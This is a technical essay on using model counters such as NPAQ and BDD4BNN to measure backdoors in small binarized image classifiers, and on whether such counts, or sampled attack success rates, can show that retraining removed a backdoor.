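Baluta and colleagues tested 84 networks with 4,692 to 53,010 parameters. The smallest architecture had two internal layers of 50 and 20 units, and the largest had three, of 200, 100 and 100 units. Some networks predicted income from 66 yes-or-no features, and the others classified MNIST digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels and converted to black and white. Before any hardening or backdoor was added, the four digit-classifying networks correctly classified between 76% and 88% of ordinary test images, well below the 99% achieved by the full-size networks that Hossain and Oates trained.

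The networks and properties gave 1,056 formulae, and NPAQ solved 1,025 (97.1%) of them within 24 hours each on a single processor core. Writing a formula never took more than a minute, even though the largest had about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses. Counting took nearly all the time, and the size of the count had little effect on how long it took.

The 97.1% figure is less impressive than it looks, because most of the formulae had few possible inputs. For 960 of them, NPAQ had to count the misclassified images among those that differ from a given image in a few pixels. In 600 of these formulae, the limit was two pixels, which leaves only 5,051 possible images. Even the largest set, with five changed pixels, has about 75 million. Running a network with 53,000 parameters on that many images takes about 4 trillion additions, which a modern processor can do in minutes, although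 Baluta and colleagues describe such sets as too large to check one by one. NPAQ failed to finish on 26 of these formulae within a day.

The other 96 formulae are a better test of the method because each has 2⁶⁶ or 2⁹⁶ possible inputs, too many to enumerate. NPAQ solved 80 of them within 12 hours and 91 within 24. The five it did not solve all involved the largest architecture, and all were among the 60 formulae about backdoors, which cover the kind of property that a removal check needs.

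Those times are for the default ε and δ. A smaller ε requires larger cells, because a count of 1,000 solutions in a cell has a smaller relative error than a count of 70. The required cell size is proportional to (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) · (1 + 1/ε)². The table shows this alongside the hours that NPAQ needed, at δ = 0.2, to count the people whose predicted income rises when only their recorded race is changed, and to count those whose predicted income rises when only their gender is changed.

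| ε | Solutions listed per cell, at most (approx.) | Hours, race | Hours, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 73 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 119 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 228 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 1,300 | 3.10 | 3.23 |

From the top row to the bottom, the cells grow 18-fold and the running time grows about 12-fold. Raising the confidence takes less computation, since confidence depends on the number of rounds. At ε = 0.1, reducing δ from 0.2 to 0.01 made these two counts take just under five times as long, around 15 hours each.

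### Exact counting with decision diagrams

Two years later, *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) replaced the estimate with an exact count. The tool converts a binarized network into binary decision diagrams. Each diagram is a flow chart that branches on one input variable at a time, in a fixed order, and ends in "yes" or "no". Identical parts of the chart share one copy. A single pass over the finished diagram counts the inputs that lead to "yes".

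Threshold constraints suit this format because each point in the diagram only has to track how many inputs have been on so far. "At least 50 of 100" therefore takes about 2,550 nodes, whereas a direct list of clauses would have 10²⁹ entries. The diagrams grow when the tool combines many units. Over all possible inputs, a network with 36 inputs and 25 internal units took three hours and over 150 million nodes, and one with 64 inputs and only ten internal units did not finish in eight hours. NPAQ's backdoor formulae leave 96 pixels free and concern networks with at least 70 internal units, so this kind of exact counting seems far from able to handle them.

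BDD4BNN does much better when the inputs stay close to a given image. It handled networks with 784 inputs and 200 internal units, as long as no more than about six pixels could change. Zhang and colleagues compared it with NPAQ at the default settings on 120 such problems with up to four changed pixels. BDD4BNN solved all 120 and NPAQ solved 115. BDD4BNN was between 5 and 1,340 times faster, averaged over the ten images in each group. These sets of images are again small enough to enumerate, so the comparison is not evidence about backdoor counts.

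The exact results provide a check on NPAQ's guarantee. Of its 115 estimates, 89 (77%) were within the guaranteed factor of 1.8, 19 were too high and seven were too low. Under the guarantee, each estimate should have at least an 80% chance of being in range. The shortfall alone is weak evidence that anything is wrong, because even if every estimate had exactly an 80% chance, 89 or fewer would be in range more than a quarter of the time.

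But almost a quarter of the estimates here were off by more than a factor of 1.8, which undermines the hope that NPAQ is far more accurate than its guarantee. That hope rested on three queries whose estimates hardly changed when ε did. One possible cause of the errors is the solver bug that Tan and colleagues later found. A user who compares counts before and after retraining would be wise to rely only on the guaranteed range.

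*Precise quantitative analysis of binarized neural networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a journal version of the work, uses several processor cores to build the diagrams. This made large cases significantly faster, but the largest networks were the same size as before, with four internal blocks and 200 hidden units.

### Faster approximate counting

The approximate method has also improved. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025), Yang, Tan and colleagues attribute much of the computation it needs to translating the network into clauses, which can produce millions of them for a network with a few hundred units. Their solver instead stores each unit as a single threshold constraint and tracks how many of the unit's inputs are known to be on and how many are undecided. If a unit needs two inputs on, and one is on while the others are known to be off,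 the solver immediately concludes that the unit is off. Avoiding the translation also removes the helper variables that cause overcounting.

Yang and colleagues tested their counter on the 960 formulae about changed pixels from the NPAQ benchmark, using the default ε and δ and a time limit of 5,000 seconds. The counter produced a certificate for every result, and a separate program checked the certificates. They obtained certified counts for 86% of the formulae, against 4% for the older clause-based approach, and report a 218-fold speedup. While building the checker, they also found and fixed a bug in their new solver.

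This is a large gain in speed and trustworthiness, but the networks are no larger, because the formulae date from 2019. The test also leaves out the 60 backdoor formulae. These may benefit just as much, since the networks have the same architectures, but with 2⁹⁶ possible inputs the counter needs many more parity constraints. Yang and colleagues call the networks that earlier solving methods can handle "toy-sized". They note that a solver with native threshold constraints can already handle networks with thousands of units for the simpler question of whether a bad input exists.

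### Networks with real-valued weights

Most neural networks are not binarized. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) study deep networks in general in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*. They prove that counting the inputs that violate a safety property is #P-complete, and they give a method that returns the exact count. Because exact counting takes a lot of computation, they also propose a randomized method with a provable probabilistic bound on the count. Their experiments use safety-critical benchmarks rather than backdoored image classifiers.

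The theoretical obstacle remains even for small networks. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. It proves that a problem of counting zeros is #P-complete for networks that are only three units wide and take a single number between 0 and 1 as input.

If a buyer converts an ordinary network to a binarized one and runs NPAQ on that, the count describes only the converted network. Zhang and colleagues cite findings that a network with reduced numerical precision does not necessarily keep the properties of the original, and binarization is the most extreme reduction. If the converted network gave the target label to hardly any triggered inputs, the conversion might have destroyed a backdoor that still works in the original. The count would be useful only if the buyer then used the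 binarized network instead of the original.

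## What NPAQ found on networks with a backdoor

Researchers often judge a backdoor by how well it works on a set of test images. Baluta and colleagues wanted to know whether it works equally well on all other images that could carry the trigger. They planted backdoors in binarized networks, the only kind NPAQ handles, and used NPAQ to estimate how often the backdoor works across all those images.

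### Twenty backdoors at three stages of training

According to the project page, *NPAQ*, Baluta and colleagues added backdoors to four networks already trained on ordinary digits, each with a different architecture. Architecture 1 has a single internal layer of 100 units, architecture 2 has layers of 50 and 20, architecture 3 has layers of 100 and 50, and architecture 4 has layers of 200, 100 and 100. They made five backdoored versions of each network, one for each of the target labels 0, 1, 4, 5 and 9.

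They adapted the planting method from an earlier attack on networks with real-valued weights. In outline, the attacker picks a trigger that strongly activates some of the network's internal units, then continues the training on a mixture of clean images and images that carry the trigger. A backdoor may become more effective as this training goes on, so Baluta and colleagues saved each of the 20 networks after 1, 10 and 30 epochs. (An epoch is one pass over the training data.) This gave them 60 snapshots and one formula for each. The property in the formula is

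P(x, y) = (x[j] = t[j] for every j in M) ∧ (y = l)

where M is the set of pixel positions that the trigger occupies, t holds the trigger's pixel values, and l is the target label. A solution is any image that carries the trigger and receives the target label, whatever its other pixels look like.

NPAQ finished 55 of these counts within a day. The five it didn't finish in that time were all for architecture 4. Four were for snapshots from the first epoch and one for a snapshot from the tenth.

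### Two measures with different denominators

For each snapshot, the paper reports, as percentages, the attack success rate on test images, labeled ACC_t, and the trigger share, PS(tr), which comes from NPAQ's count.

Baluta and colleagues define PS(tr) as a percentage of "the size of input space", which must mean the number of images that carry the trigger, not the number of all possible images. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, but they give the size of the space as 2⁹⁶, counting only the pixels that are free to vary, so the trigger must fix four pixels. The results fit this reading. Only one image in 16 carries a given pattern of four pixels, so PS(tr) could never exceed 6.25% if it were a percentage of all images, and the highest value in the paper is 70.31%.

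The trigger shares are coarse, although they are reported to two decimal places. Because ApproxMC scales up from a single cell, each share is a fairly small whole number divided by a power of two. For example, 70.31% is 45/64, and 42.97%, which appears twice for architecture 1 and target 1, is 55/128. Two identical estimates are therefore weak evidence that the true counts are identical.

The table shows seven of the 20 networks, with both measures in percent.

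| Architecture | Target | Trigger share, epoch 1 | Trigger share, epoch 10 | Trigger share, epoch 30 | Attack success, epoch 1 | Attack success, epoch 10 | Attack success, epoch 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 39.06 | 13.67 | 5.76 | 50.75 | 72.90 | 68.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 42.97 | 70.31 | 42.97 | 43.49 | 74.20 | 67.63 |
| 1 | 9 | 2.29 | 12.11 | 0.19 | 53.67 | 61.85 | 77.70 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.51 | 1.46 | 9.38 | 27.98 | 48.30 | 59.36 |
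| 3 | 9 | 6.84 | 3.32 | 1.15 | 26.51 | 29.12 | 46.51 |
| 4 | 1 | timeout | timeout | 0.87 | 8.57 | 54.39 | 78.10 |
| 4 | 5 | 19.92 | 13.67 | 25.39 | 8.83 | 8.44 | 11.96 |

### The count fell while the attack improved

For architecture 1 and target 9, the trigger share fell from 2.29% after one epoch to 0.19% after 30, while the attack success rate on test images rose from 53.67% to 77.70%. Someone who saw only the counts would wrongly conclude that the backdoor had almost disappeared.

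The fall is too large for the margin of error to explain. The later estimate is about 8% of the earlier one, and under the rule for comparing two estimates, anything below 31% is enough to certify a fall. With at least 60% confidence, the true share after 30 epochs was no more than about 27% of the true share after one. Zhang and colleagues found that NPAQ's estimates can miss their guaranteed range, but for the true share not to have fallen, the two estimates would have to be wrong in opposite directions by a combined factor of 12.

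This network is an extreme case of a common pattern. Sixteen of the 20 networks have a count for both the first and the last snapshot. In eight of these, the trigger share fell while the attack success rate rose. Both measures rose in five and fell in two, and in the remaining one the success rate rose while the estimated share stayed the same. The two-estimate rule certifies four of the eight decreases in trigger share, each with the same 60% confidence.

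In two snapshots of architecture 4, both taken after 30 epochs, the attack's success rate and the trigger share ranked very differently. With target 1, the attack worked on 78.10% of the test images, the fourth-highest rate among all 60 snapshots, but the trigger share was 0.87%, among the lowest. With target 5, the trigger share was 25.39%, the tenth-highest of the 55, although the attack worked on only 11.96% of the test images.

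### Nearly all the images are static

The two measures cover different images. About 8 × 10²⁸ images carry the trigger, and almost all of them are static, with each free pixel black or white at random. Even if 10²⁰ of them looked like digits, that would be only one in 800 million. The trigger share therefore measures almost entirely how the network handles static, which no user would submit. A backdoor could work on every image anyone ever shows the network without visibly changing the trigger share.

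Training on digits that carry the trigger changes the weights until the network gives those digits the target label. The training set contains no static, so these changes affect how the network labels static only as a side effect, and those labels can differ greatly between snapshots. For architecture 1 and target 9, the share of static labelled 9 rose from 2.29% to 12.11%, then fell to 0.19%, while the success rate on test images rose throughout.

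The trigger share also seems to depend heavily on the target digit. Averaged over the finished counts, it was about 20% for target 5 and about 3% for target 9. The attacks were no weaker for target 9, working on about 50% of test images on the same snapshots, compared with 44% for target 5. A likely explanation is that these networks label a lot of static as 5 and very little as 9, with or without a backdoor.

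### Ten agreements out of twenty

To summarise the divergence, Baluta and colleagues ask which of each network's three snapshots an attacker should prefer. The snapshot with the highest trigger share also has the highest attack success rate in only ten of the 20 networks. They take this as evidence that success on the test images is a poor guide to success elsewhere.

That conclusion is right, but the figure of ten is weak support for it. Two unrelated measures would agree for about a third of the networks, or six or seven. One of the ten agreements is automatic, because only one count finished for architecture 4 and target 1. Many of the disagreements are also within the margin of error. For architecture 3 and target 5, the first snapshot has the highest trigger share, at 26.56%, while the last has the highest success rate and a trigger share of 18.75%. With a permitted error of a factor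 of 1.8, either snapshot could have the higher true share. At the default settings, the guarantee certifies a difference in the true shares for only three of the ten disagreements.

In the preprint, Baluta and colleagues observe only that the two measures differ significantly. In the published version, they add that for the networks where the choices disagree, an attack meant to reach as many inputs as possible "will fail on most inputs out-of-distribution" that carry the trigger. That is true of nearly every snapshot, since only one of the 55 estimated trigger shares is above 50%. These backdoors mostly fail on static whichever measure the attacker uses to choose a snapshot, but that doesn't matter to an attacker who wants a stamped 7 classified as a 9.

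### The missing baseline

Whether a trigger share of 5% is high or low depends on the same network's share before anyone planted the backdoor. Baluta and colleagues give that baseline for their toy network but not for the digit networks, where the results start after the first epoch of poisoned training.

Without a baseline, the counts cannot show that planting the backdoor raised the trigger share. If a network divided the triggered images evenly among the ten labels, each label would get 10%, and the target label got less than that in 32 of the 55 finished counts.

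The closest thing to a baseline is architecture 4 with target 5, where the backdoor hardly worked. After one epoch, the network labeled 8.83% of test images carrying the trigger as 5. About 9% of MNIST's test images are fives, so a clean network would score roughly the same if the test set included them. Yet the trigger share for this snapshot was 19.92%. A network with almost no working backdoor can apparently give the target label to a fifth of all triggered images. That is about 100 times the share for the network whose attack succeeded on 77.70% of test images.

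The missing counts would have been easy to set up. Baluta, Shen and colleagues released the four clean networks alongside the backdoored ones, and their instructions for *NPAQ* describe a query that counts the images with a given trigger and label. At most 20 more counts would have covered every backdoor in the experiment, though some of those for architecture 4 might have timed out.

The backdoors were also weaker than most in the literature. The highest attack success rate in the experiment was 83.18%, whereas Hossain and Oates reached 99.92% on full-size digits with ordinary networks. Baluta and colleagues do not report how well these 60 snapshots classify clean images, so it is unclear whether a buyer would have accepted them. The experiment does not show whether a stronger attack would bring the two measures closer together, as it might if the trigger overrode everything else in the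 image, including static.

### No count after benign retraining

Baluta and colleagues did not repeat the count after benign retraining. Every snapshot came from training that was inserting a backdoor, so whenever the trigger share fell, it did so during the attack.

Nobody seems to have published such a recount since. *NPAQ Benchmarks* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a set of test problems for counting programs, includes backdoor formulae for the three smaller architectures, built from snapshots at the same three stages of poisoned training. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which followed up the NPAQ work, presents PROVERO, a tool that gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a count. PROVERO handles networks with up to 50 million internal units, but the paper's comparison with another verifier concerns altered pixels rather than backdoors. Zhang and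 colleagues also applied their exact counter to altered pixels, and to explaining a network's decisions.

In September 2026, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* reviewed the formal work on backdoors. It describes a procedure for certifying that no trigger of a given shape reaches a given success rate, and a proof that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test will detect. It mentions no study that counted triggered inputs before and after retraining.

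## Whether a low count shows that retraining worked

Even without a published recount, the surveys' claim could still be right in principle. It rests on an argument that neither Pan nor Wang and colleagues spell out. The argument seems to need five premises:

1. The user knows the trigger's pixels, its position and the target label.
2. The property written from these facts describes the whole backdoor.
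3. A count that weights all images equally reflects the images that matter.
4. Some level of the count separates networks whose backdoor has gone from networks that still have one.
5. NPAQ can encode the network and finish the count.

If all five are true, a low enough count after retraining shows that the backdoor has gone.

The premise about encoding holds for many small binarized networks but for almost no network that a buyer would download, though that may change. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output is safe when its inputs follow a given distribution. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of inputs that meet a condition in convolutional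 networks, a common kind for photographs, and applies the method to stickers that cover part of an image. Such attacks usually fix the picture and vary the sticker, whereas a removal check fixes the sticker and varies the rest of the picture, which leaves far more pixels free. Even if a tool could quickly do the count for any network, anyone relying on a low count would still have to defend the other four premises.

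### When the trigger is a reconstruction

A researcher who planted a backdoor knows its trigger, as does a company that has caught an attacker's image and can see the odd square in the corner. Most buyers don't know the trigger. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) similarly criticizes methods for cleaning networks because they implicitly assume that somebody already knows there is a backdoor.

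The best reply is that a buyer can reconstruct the trigger from the network. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, treat each label l in turn as the suspected target and look for the smallest patch that sends nearly all clean images to it. They minimise

Σ L(f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ), l) + λ · |m|

over m and Δ. Here Δ holds the colours of the patch, and m gives each pixel a value between 0 (keep the image) and 1 (overwrite it). The sum of these values, |m|, measures the size of the patch, and λ sets how heavily size counts. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, it is probably the target.

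Reconstruction worked well on four networks with backdoors from poisoned training data. The reconstructed patch appeared in the right place each time, though on MNIST its size was 12 instead of 16 because several pixels were missing. Missing pixels make a count less informative about the real trigger. If a reconstruction on black-and-white images omits four pixels and gets the rest right, only one in 16 of the images that carry the reconstructed trigger also carries the real one. A trigger share of 2% for the reconstruction would then allow a share of up to 32% for the real trigger, and only a count of zero would be certain to hold for both.

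Reconstruction did worse on two face-recognition networks from a different attack, which Baluta and colleagues adapted for their own backdoors. The reconstructed trigger patch was much smaller than the original and in a different part of the image. Wang, Yao and colleagues then tried to repair one of these networks by switching off the 30% of units in one layer that reacted most to the reconstructed trigger. Afterwards, the reconstructed trigger worked 10.1% of the time and the original worked 87.3% of the time, so the repair would have looked successful in a test that used only the reconstruction.

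That gap is probably larger than a user of benign retraining should expect, because the repair targeted the same patch used to test it, whereas benign retraining doesn't use the patch. But errors in reconstructing the trigger can mislead even without such targeting. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) moved a 3-by-3-pixel trigger by only two or three pixels on CIFAR-10 images, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to below 50%, although nobody had repaired the network. A user who retrained the network and then tested it with the trigger slightly out of place could credit the retraining with the whole drop.

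One can also repeat the trigger reconstruction after retraining. Finding a new small patch would be good evidence that the repair had failed. Finding none is weaker evidence that it worked, because the search follows gradients and can miss a trigger that exists.

### Asking whether any trigger works

A buyer who distrusts reconstructions might prefer to ask whether any trigger at all still works. For triggers t of a stated shape, the question is

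∃t : |{x : f(x stamped with t) = l}| ≥ k

where ∃ means "there exists" and k is the number of images at which the buyer would call the trigger effective. The part after the colon is an ordinary count. The "exists" in front of it makes the problem harder.

Counting over the trigger's pixels and position as well as the images gives an average over all triggers, which a single working trigger barely changes. On an image of 10 by 10 pixels, a black-and-white patch of 2 by 2 has 16 patterns and 81 positions, or 1,296 possible triggers. If every trigger sends 2% of images to the target, the joint share is 2%. If one trigger works on every image and the rest stay at 2%, the joint share is 2.08%, which is too close to 2% for any realistic ε to separate them.

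Complexity theory gives a more general reason to expect that finding a trigger is hard, even with a fast way to count exactly. By Toda's theorem, which Baluta and colleagues cite, a fast program that could consult an exact counter just once could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, which contains the problems that put a fixed number of alternating "exists" and "for all" in front of a quick check. Putting an "exists" in front of a count leads to a class called NP^PP, whose problems one could solve by guessing an answer and checking it with a counter's help. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in this class remain hard even with a fast counter, though nobody has proved it. Chakraborty, Meel and colleagues (2014) note in *Distribution-Aware Sampling and Weighted Model Counting for SAT* that a problem called MAP is complete for NP^PP, which means that no problem in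 the class is harder. In its general form, the task in MAP is to choose values for some variables that maximize the total weight over the remaining ones. The search for a trigger has the same form, since one chooses the trigger's pixels and counts over the rest of the image. Restricting the search to binarized networks does not make it easier, because any CNF formula can become such a network.

For very small patches, every trigger can be checked by brute force. With ten target labels, the 1,296 triggers need 12,960 separate counts. If each count takes a day, all of them would take 35 years on one processor core, or less than a month on 500 cores. To keep the chance of any wrong estimate below 5%, δ would have to be about four in a million for each count.

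### Backdoors that the property leaves out

Even a user who knows one trigger exactly may not know the whole backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues trained a traffic-sign network to give the same target label in response to any of nine white squares, placed in the corners, along the edges and at the centre. Each square worked more than 90% of the time. One round of reconstruction and repair found and fixed only one square. Three rounds brought the success rates of all nine below 5%, so some repairs must have weakened squares that the search had not found. A count for one square could therefore reach zero while another still worked, and a user who knew of only one would have no reason to count the others.

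A backdoor can also affect only one class of image, like the one Wang, Yao and colleagues planted in a network that classifies digits. If a trigger makes the network classify every seven as a zero but doesn't affect other digits, its success rate over the digits one to nine is about 11%. An 11% success rate after retraining could therefore come from a weak backdoor that affects all digits or from one that always works on sevens. Reporting the rate for each original digit separately would distinguish the two. This is easy with a labelled test set but hard with a count over all images, because most of them aren't digits.

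The trigger may not be a fixed pattern at all. Baluta and colleagues mention that it can be a transformation of the image, but their backdoor property covers only given pixel values in given places. Their framework can do better. Let S be the attacker's stamping rule, which turns a clean image x₁ into a triggered image x₂. The property is then

(x₂ = S(x₁)) ∧ (f(x₂) = l)

If S mirrors the image, the formula only has to match pixels on the left with pixels on the right. If S adds a different pattern to every image, the attacker may have used a neural network to generate the patterns, and the formula could include a binarized version of that network. So the objection that NPAQ cannot express such triggers is mostly wrong. The user still needs to know S, which is much harder to guess than a white square.

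Even a correct description of S would cover only what the network does now. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* that networks whose backdoors seemed to have been removed quickly regained them after brief training on a few poisoned images, while clean networks did not acquire them. No count of the networks' outputs before that training would have revealed this difference.

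### Giving natural images more weight

A uniform count does not reflect the images that matter for the networks in the NPAQ paper, where a trigger share of 0.19% coincided with an attack success rate of 77.70%. Weighted counting, which Baluta and colleagues leave to future work, could fix this by giving each solution its own weight instead of counting it as 1. If an image's weight is the probability that a user would submit it, the total weight of all triggered images that are classified as the target is the attack success rate in real use.

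Before NPAQ, Chakraborty and colleagues had adapted ApproxMC to weights and proved the same kind of (ε, δ) guarantee. Their method needs an upper limit on the "tilt", the largest weight of any solution divided by the smallest, and its running time grows with that limit. For images the tilt is enormous. Suppose that each of 96 free pixels independently takes its usual colour 90% of the time. The most likely image is then 9⁹⁶, or about 4 × 10⁹¹, times as likely as the least likely one. Chakraborty and colleagues also describe a version for large tilts, which needs a more powerful solver and a known formula for the weights.

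Independent pixels allow a simpler method. *A Model Counter's Guide to Probabilistic Systems* (2019) turns weights into biased coins so that an ordinary counter can be used. For example, a pixel that should be white three quarters of the time becomes the result of two fair coin flips, and is black only if both come up tails. The counter counts coin flips instead of images, so tilt is no longer a problem. Four flips per pixel allow any probability in sixteenths and turn 96 input variables into 384.

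The harder problem is that the pixels of a digit are not independent. An image drawn pixel by pixel from the average brightness of handwritten sevens is a speckled smudge, so these weights would only replace one kind of noise with another. *Exploiting Structure in Weighted Model Counting Approaches to Probabilistic Inference* (2014) describes how to include dependence by encoding a Bayesian network, a model in which the probability of each variable depends on a few others. If each pixel depended on four neighbours, each would need a table of 16 probabilities. Such a model might produce convincing pieces of pen stroke, but it would have trouble joining them into the closed loop of a zero.

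A more promising route is to add a generator to the formula, a network G that turns random bits z into realistic digits. The tool then counts the values of z for which G(z), stamped with the trigger, receives the target label. NPAQ's definition of a property already allows several networks, so a binarized generator would fit. In *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024) argue more generally for including a learned model of the inputs in what is verified. They test fairness, robustness and similar properties rather than backdoors, and they regard large systems as an open challenge.

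The weights should describe images before the stamp is added. Morettin and colleagues define their probabilities conditionally, as the chance that the output is right given that the input meets some condition. If the condition were "the corner is white", the weights would favour natural images that happen to have a white corner, such as a badly centred 2. An attacker instead paints the corner of an ordinary image.

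The result would still apply to the generator's digits rather than people's handwriting. If the probability of any set of images differs by at most d between the two distributions, the real attack success rate is within d of the generated one. If d is 5 percentage points, the real rate could be as high as 5% even when the generated rate is zero, and nobody knows how to prove a small d for handwriting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which places generators inside specifications for other purposes, suggests examining the inputs that fail to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. A user of NPAQ could do this too, because the counter lists dozens of solutions while estimating the count. But anyone who has a good generator can also draw images from it and test them directly.

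### What the count should fall to

Retraining should not aim for a count of zero, because some triggered inputs, such as zeros stamped with the white square, should get the target label. If no image with the square received the label 0, the network would still be reacting to the trigger, and an attacker could use the square to keep the network from recognizing zeros.

One alternative is to compare the retrained network with a clean one, which fits the modest meaning of removal exactly. Equal counts are not quite enough, because two networks can label different images 0 in equal numbers. A stricter test counts the triggered images that the retrained network labels 0 and the clean one does not. But clean networks differ among themselves, so a single one is an unreliable standard. With 19 clean networks, a retrained network no different from them would have the highest of the 20 counts only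 5% of the time. Having the highest count is therefore some evidence that the backdoor remains, though a lower rank doesn't prove that it has gone. Buyers have no clean network, so this criterion suits only researchers testing a retraining method.

Another option is to exclude images whose true label is the target. Li, Zhai and colleagues define the attack success rate this way:

Pr[ f(x stamped with t) = l | true label of x ≠ l ]

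Counting only images whose true label is not zero works well on a labelled test set. But true labels aren't available for a formula over all images, and static has no true label. A second classifier could supply labels, but it would have to be trustworthy, so the user would again need a clean network. A generator that takes the desired digit as an input would solve the problem, because the user could request every digit except zero.

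The third criterion needs neither a clean network nor true labels. It applies the same network to each image twice, without and with the trigger, and counts the images whose label changes to the target:

(x₁[j] = 0 and x₂[j] = t[j] for every j in M) ∧ (x₁[j] = x₂[j] for every other j) ∧ (f(x₁) ≠ l) ∧ (f(x₂) = l)

The first condition makes the trigger's pixels black in the plain image, as they are in the corner of a real digit's image. Baluta and colleagues use the same construction to count people whose predicted income changes with their recorded gender, so NPAQ can express it. The count excludes a genuine zero if the network classifies it correctly without the trigger.

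The toy network shows that this criterion can miss a problem. The altered network f₂ outputs 0 for every input without the trigger. Switching the trigger on can never change an output to 0, so the joint count is zero for f₂, as it is for the original network, even though the trigger share doubled. The two networks differ on the clean input 1, 1, 0, where f₂ outputs 0 and the original network's rules give 1. Users of the joint count should therefore also check accuracy on clean inputs.

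Zero is not the right threshold under any of the three criteria, because an innocent patch causes some errors too. As a rough guide, in the NPAQ paper's four clean digit networks, changing exactly four pixels of a test image changed the label in 16% to 24% of cases on average. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine other labels, an ordinary four-pixel patch would send about 2% of digits to any given target. How far above that level is acceptable depends on the risk. A trigger that works 3% of the time is tolerable in a mail-sorting machine, but not on a door where a spy can keep trying.

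For a buyer, the best choice seems to be the joint count plus a test of clean accuracy, because the trigger is the only thing they require that the buyer doesn't have. A researcher should add clean networks.

### A complete test with invented numbers

Suppose that a researcher plants a backdoor in a small binarized digit network, retrains the network on clean data and wants to use the joint count to certify the result. Before counting, the researcher writes down the trigger (a white 2-by-2-pixel square in the bottom-right corner), the target label 0 and a tolerance. The retrained network passes if the square changes at most twice as many labels to 0 as it does in a clean network. The settings are ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, and there are 2⁹⁶ images with a black corner. All the figures in this example are invented.

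| Network | Estimated share of images that change to 0 | True share, if the bound holds |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 41% | 37.2% to 45.1% |
| After retraining | 1.2% | 1.09% to 1.32% |
| Clean network | 0.9% | 0.81% to 0.99% |

The count before retraining is a check on whether the property detects the backdoor. If that count were as low as the clean network's, the property would not be detecting the backdoor, and a low count after retraining would not be evidence that the backdoor had been removed. Here the count before retraining is at least 37 times as high as the clean network's.

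Each range has at most a 2% chance of being wrong, so all three hold with a probability of at least 94%. In the worst case, the retrained network's share is 1.32% and the clean network's is just under 0.82%, a ratio of about 1.61, so the retrained network passes. With the default ε of 0.8, the same estimates would have given a worst-case ratio of 4.32, and the network would have failed.

The guarantee licenses this sentence:

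> With probability at least 94% over the counter's random choices, adding this square in this corner changes this retrained network's label to 0 for 1.09% to 1.32% of the 2⁹⁶ black-and-white images with a black corner. The corresponding ranges are 37.2% to 45.1% before retraining and 0.81% to 0.99% for this clean network.

The same ranges show that the square still works slightly better in the retrained network than in the clean one, since 1.09% is more than 0.99%. Under the strictest reading of the modest sense, the backdoor is not quite gone. But a second clean network might have a share of 1.3%, which would reverse that conclusion.

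Nearly all of the 2⁹⁶ images are random noise, so the claim would remain true even if the square still turned every handwritten 7 into a 0. To rule that out, the researcher would have to count over digits produced by a generator, and the claim would then have to specify which generator.

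## Estimating the attack success rate by sampling

Someone who knows the trigger can test a retrained network without a counting program. They stamp the trigger on fresh images whose true label is not the target, measure the attack success rate, and use elementary statistics to bound the error. This works for networks of any size, with any kind of weights, because the tester only has to run the network. The tester can use real images, so images of random static don't dominate the result.

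### How many images the test needs

If the tester draws n images independently and the true success rate is r, Hoeffding's inequality gives

Pr[ |estimate − r| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to equal 0.05. A margin t of one percentage point then requires n = ln 40 / (2 · 0.01²), or about 18,400 images, regardless of the size of the network or the number of pixels. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. Of the 10,000 test images in MNIST, 9,020 are not zeros, and for a backdoor with the target label 0, those 9,020 give a margin of about 1.4 points.

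The 95% refers to the draw of the images, whereas NPAQ's δ refers to the random bits inside the counter.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every true rate, which makes it loose near zero, where a tester hopes the rate will be after retraining. If no trial succeeds, the formula for repeated retraining gives a tighter limit, with images in place of retrainings. A trigger with a success rate of 0.03% has just under a 5% chance of failing on 10,000 images in a row. So 10,000 trials without a success show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.03%. As a rule of thumb, the limit after n trials without a success is 3/n. The binomial distribution also gives limits for tests with some successes. The table lists upper limits on the true rate at 95% confidence.

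| Successes in 10,000 trials | Limit from the binomial distribution | Limit from Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 1.22% |
| 10 | 0.17% | 1.32% |
| 100 | 1.18% | 2.22% |

These limits assume that the tester chose the number of images in advance. A tester who keeps adding images and stops when the result looks good will too often report a limit below the true success rate.

### Independent images from the right distribution

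Near-duplicates break the independence assumption. Suppose 10,000 photographs of faces consist of ten similar shots of each of 1,000 people, and the network treats all the shots of one person alike. The test then has only 1,000 independent trials, and zero successes give an upper limit of 0.3% instead of 0.03%.

The images also have to be new to the network. If the tester stamps images from the retraining set, the trigger may work less often on them than on other images, because the network has already learned their correct labels. Using the test images to decide when to stop retraining causes a similar bias. Comparing several finished networks on the same images is less of a problem. With 20 networks, dividing the permitted 5% error by 20 keeps the chance that any of the 20 limits is wrong to at most 5%, and the limit for zero successes only rises from 0.03% to 0.06%.

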